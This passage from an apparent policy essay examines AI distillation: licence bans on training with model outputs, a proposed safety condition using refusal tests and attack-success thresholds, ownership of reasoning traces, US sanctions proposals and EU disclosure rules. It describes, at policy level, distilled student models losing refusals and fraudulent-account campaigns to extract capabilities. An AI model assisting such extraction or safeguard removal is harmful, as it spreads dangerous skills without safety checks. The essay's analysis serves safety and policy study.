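| DeepSeek-R1 (MIT) | Yes | None for outputs |
| gpt-oss and most open Qwen models (Apache 2.0) | Yes | None for outputs |
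| Qwen2.5-72B (Qwen license) | Yes | Credit Qwen in the documentation |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.3 | Yes | Begin the new model's name with "Llama" |

The bans on competing models could still make people safer, because a model that can replace GPT or Claude is more likely to have dangerous skills than a sentiment classifier. But whether a model competes with them is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. A narrow chemistry model that competes with nobody might help someone make a weapon, and the developer of a competing model might test it thoroughly before release.

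### What a safety condition would need

None of the terms compared here gives developers a general right to train on outputs if the student model keeps its safeguards or passes a safety test. OpenAI comes closest by allowing exceptions for approved partners. It considers each partner's "applicable safeguards", among other factors, but publishes no standard for developers to meet.

Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 3.3 forbids intentionally removing safety measures, but fine-tuning on mathematics can weaken refusals unintentionally. DeepSeek's first license for V3 counted a model as a derivative of V3 if it was trained on V3's outputs to perform like V3. Developers of a derivative had to pass on a list of forbidden uses, such as military ones, to anyone who received it, but they didn't have to make the model refuse anything. DeepSeek switched to the MIT license when it updated V3 in March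 2025.

A condition aimed at safety could borrow that definition of a derivative and add five things:

1. It would cover every way of using the outputs, including grading and filtering, and any later model trained on the student.
2. It would specify the refusal tests, which could be the same ones that a careful publisher of traces would run.
3. It would set limits on harmful answers and on refusals of harmless requests. The limits should be absolute, because a student whose parent is a base model may have no meaningful earlier score.
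4. It would require a separate test of dangerous skills with the student's refusals removed.
5. It would name who checks the results and what the developer must do after a failure.

The limits also need to allow for chance. Suppose a license required an attack success rate (ASR) below 5% on the 313 StrongREJECT prompts. A student that fulfilled 15 of the prompts would score 4.8%, but its true rate could easily be 6% or 7%. We could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 5% only if the student fulfilled about 8 prompts or fewer.

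Honest developers could probably meet the refusal limits with little extra data, since adding 50 safety examples restored most refusals in one experiment. Malicious developers would ignore the condition, and it couldn't preserve external safeguards once a student model's weights were public.

Providers have a commercial reason not to offer such a license, because it would help competitors copy their models. They might be more willing to offer it to universities, or for older models they no longer sell.

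### Who owns a trace

A provider would have stronger legal tools if it owned its models' outputs, because it could enforce copyright against people who never agreed to its terms as well as against customers. But OpenAI's 2025 agreement assigns the company's rights in the output, "if any", to the customer. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic's commercial terms do the same for customers who comply with them.

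The words "if any" matter because there may be no rights to assign. In January 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone don't make someone the author of an AI's output, according to Terms.Law, a legal information site. Nobody at the provider writes the trace either, so an ordinary reasoning trace probably has no copyright owner in the United States. Anthropic may therefore gain little by withholding its rights from customers who break the rules.

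Hidden reasoning might be better protected as a trade secret, since US law protects valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A provider that encrypts traces and blocks attempts to extract them has a plausible claim, but a much weaker one for answers it sells to anyone with an account. *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude*, a post on the intellectual property blog *IPKat*, is similarly skeptical, finding no obvious reason for the law to single out probing a public AI service with prompts.

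### When someone reposts the traces

Contracts are the main legal protection for visible outputs, but they bind only the people who accept them. If a customer posts 100,000 of Claude's answers online and a stranger trains a chatbot on them, the customer may have broken Anthropic's ban on helping others try to build a competing model. The stranger never agreed to Anthropic's terms, so Anthropic would need some other claim against them, such as one based on trade secrets.

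OpenAI's policy now deals more directly with customers whose outputs, obtained through ordinary use or evaluation, are later supplied for training a substitute. That gives OpenAI a stronger claim against a customer who knowingly supplies a distiller, but it still has no contract claim against someone who never agreed to its terms. Researchers who post transcripts so that others can check their work also have a new reason to worry, because they can't control who downloads the transcripts.

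A provider could instead forbid customers to share outputs at all. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* does this for some unfinished products, with exceptions for several models. Banning sharing for all products would make most commercial uses impossible, since customers pay for text and code that they can give to other people.

### Remedies beyond closing accounts

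OpenAI's 2025 agreement sends most disputes to arbitration but lets the company ask a court to stop unauthorized use. It rules out claims for lost profits, except against customers who break the usage restrictions. It also caps damages at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, unless the customer was grossly negligent or acted with willful misconduct. A company that opened thousands of fraudulent accounts would probably fall under the exception to this cap.

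Winning would still be difficult. The provider would have to prove who was behind the accounts and, to claim large damages, that the outputs helped build a competing product. A judgment from a California court is also worth little if the defendant has no assets that American courts can reach. A lawsuit is therefore a more realistic threat to an American startup than to a Chinese company working through intermediaries. ConductAtlas adds that restrictions on competitive use can raise antitrust questions if a company uses them to shut out competitors.

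Terms of use can also help providers detect distillation, but when customers use a model through a cloud company, the model's developer may see little of the traffic. CNAS gives the example of AWS, which promises customers that it won't share their inputs and outputs with model providers. Services that route requests to many models can also hide who sent them.

Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* address part of this problem. For models it designates as "Covered Models", Anthropic may keep inputs and outputs, including those from cloud platforms, and review them for safety, even if it has agreed with a customer to keep less data. Anthropic can therefore look for distillation campaigns it would otherwise miss, but customers such as hospitals and law firms lose some privacy because of what distillers do.

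OpenAI shares signs of distillation with other providers, but CNAS reports that legal constraints and privacy requirements restrict sharing them in real time. A distiller that splits its requests among several providers may look like a small customer to each.

### The US memorandum and the bill in Congress

The US government has begun to target companies that private contracts can't reach. On April 23, 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued National Security and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4), signed by Michael Kratsios. According to CNAS, the memo found that foreign entities, mostly based in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. It also previewed steps to help companies defend themselves and to hold the foreign entities accountable.

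Congress is considering stronger measures. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) on April 15. It would do three main things, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports it:

- The government would assess foreign attacks that extract capabilities from closed American models.
- It would publish a list of the attackers.
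- It could impose sanctions on them or add them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations that need a license to receive certain American goods and technology.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on April 22. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) estimated on May 28 that carrying it out would cost $35 million through 2031. Congress does not appear to have passed it since. 日本時事新聞 reports that on November 20 OpenAI was still calling for legislation of this kind. If the bill doesn't become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

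The Entity List may not deter companies that are already on it. The Commerce Department added SenseTime to the list in 2019 and Zhipu in January 2025, yet Anthropic named both in its September 2026 report on distillation. Financial sanctions could hurt more, because they can cut a company off from American banks and customers. They could also affect people uninvolved in distillation, such as American developers who pay for a sanctioned company's API.

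Supporters also connect the bill with export controls on chips. FDD Action argues that distillation lets Chinese companies get around those controls by copying American models instead of training their own. OpenAI also supports tighter chip controls. But a developer who distills a model still needs chips to train the student and run it for customers. Chip controls could limit both, though they would hardly affect a small student like s1.1, which needs very little computing power.

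Neither the memorandum nor the bill, as these sources describe them, requires anyone to measure a student model's safety. A government could list a company for distilling Claude without checking whether the resulting model refuses harmful requests.

### Disclosure in the European Union

The European Union instead relies on disclosure. Its AI Act requires developers who offer general-purpose models there, including open-weight ones, to publish a summary of their training data. In the European Commission's template for the summary, developers must state whether they used synthetic data, including data made for distillation, and which models on the market generated it. If developers answer honestly, researchers can learn which teacher model a student model had. This information is missing from most of the disputes about Chinese models.

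However, many small student models fall outside the rule. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer who modifies someone else's model normally takes on these duties only if modifying it uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Training s1.1 used a tiny fraction of that, yet the model's refusals changed a great deal. The template covers where the data came from, but not how the student's safety compares with its parent's.

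### Objections to the bans

The most common objection is that AI companies are hypocritical, because they trained their models on other people's writing, often without asking, and now forbid others to train on what those models write. PC Gamer's *Anthropic says it has identified thousands of fraudulent accounts* compares Anthropic's complaints about distillation with its own record. A US court ruled in Anthropic's favor on fair use, but the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had pirated books.

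Providers can reply that distillers accepted a contract and then broke it, often under false names, whereas most authors had no contract with Anthropic. That distinction matters in court, but it doesn't answer the moral complaint, because authors never had a chance to set terms. The hypocrisy is a good reason to distrust the word "theft", but it has no bearing on the safety argument that distillation spreads dangerous skills.

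The bans can also hinder research. Under Anthropic's usage policy, outside researchers need the company's permission to train a student model on Claude's outputs, so Anthropic can decide who checks its claim that Claude's safeguards don't transfer. OpenAI permits research within its rules but prohibits "unsolicited safety testing". Researchers also may not know whether a small reasoning model counts as a substitute for GPT.

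Researchers can use open-weight teachers instead, as most published experiments do. Those experiments can answer general questions about distillation but can't show what happens with the most capable closed models. A research exemption that caps the number of outputs would be hard to design, because a thousand traces are enough to train a useful student. Providers could instead let approved researchers train students freely as long as they publish their results and keep the weights private. This would protect the provider's business and allow an independent test.

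Another complaint is that the rules mainly burden people who obey them. A university lawyer may stop a harmless project because the terms are unclear, while a company with thousands of fake accounts carries on. The rules still give providers clear grounds for closing accounts, and they probably discourage large companies that have American customers and assets to lose. But their effect on model safety worldwide is limited as long as anyone can legally distill a strong open-weight model and skip the safety training.

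Critics also suspect that governments are presenting foreign-policy aims as safety aims, and the bill's supporters give them some reason to. In WIRX's *Huizenga legislation seeks to prevent theft of AI technology from US firms*, Huizenga described distillation as intellectual property theft and a new form of "Chinese economic coercion". Moolenaar promised further legislation "to keep our advantage over our adversary" in the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration’s Actions to Stop China’s AI Theft*. The bill's stated purpose is to protect national security by preventing foreign adversaries from extracting features of closed, American-owned models.

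The two aims overlap. CNAS reports that China's security services use models from DeepSeek and other developers for surveillance and military work, and warns that more capable models would help hackers break into American networks. Slowing the spread of those capabilities could make people safer even if the distilled models refused every harmful request from ordinary users.

But the bill would treat two equally dangerous student models differently. A Chinese company that distilled Claude could face sanctions even if it then added excellent safety training, while an American company that distilled R1, lost its student's refusals and released the weights would fall outside the bill. A law written mainly for safety would cover both companies and require each to show how its student behaves.
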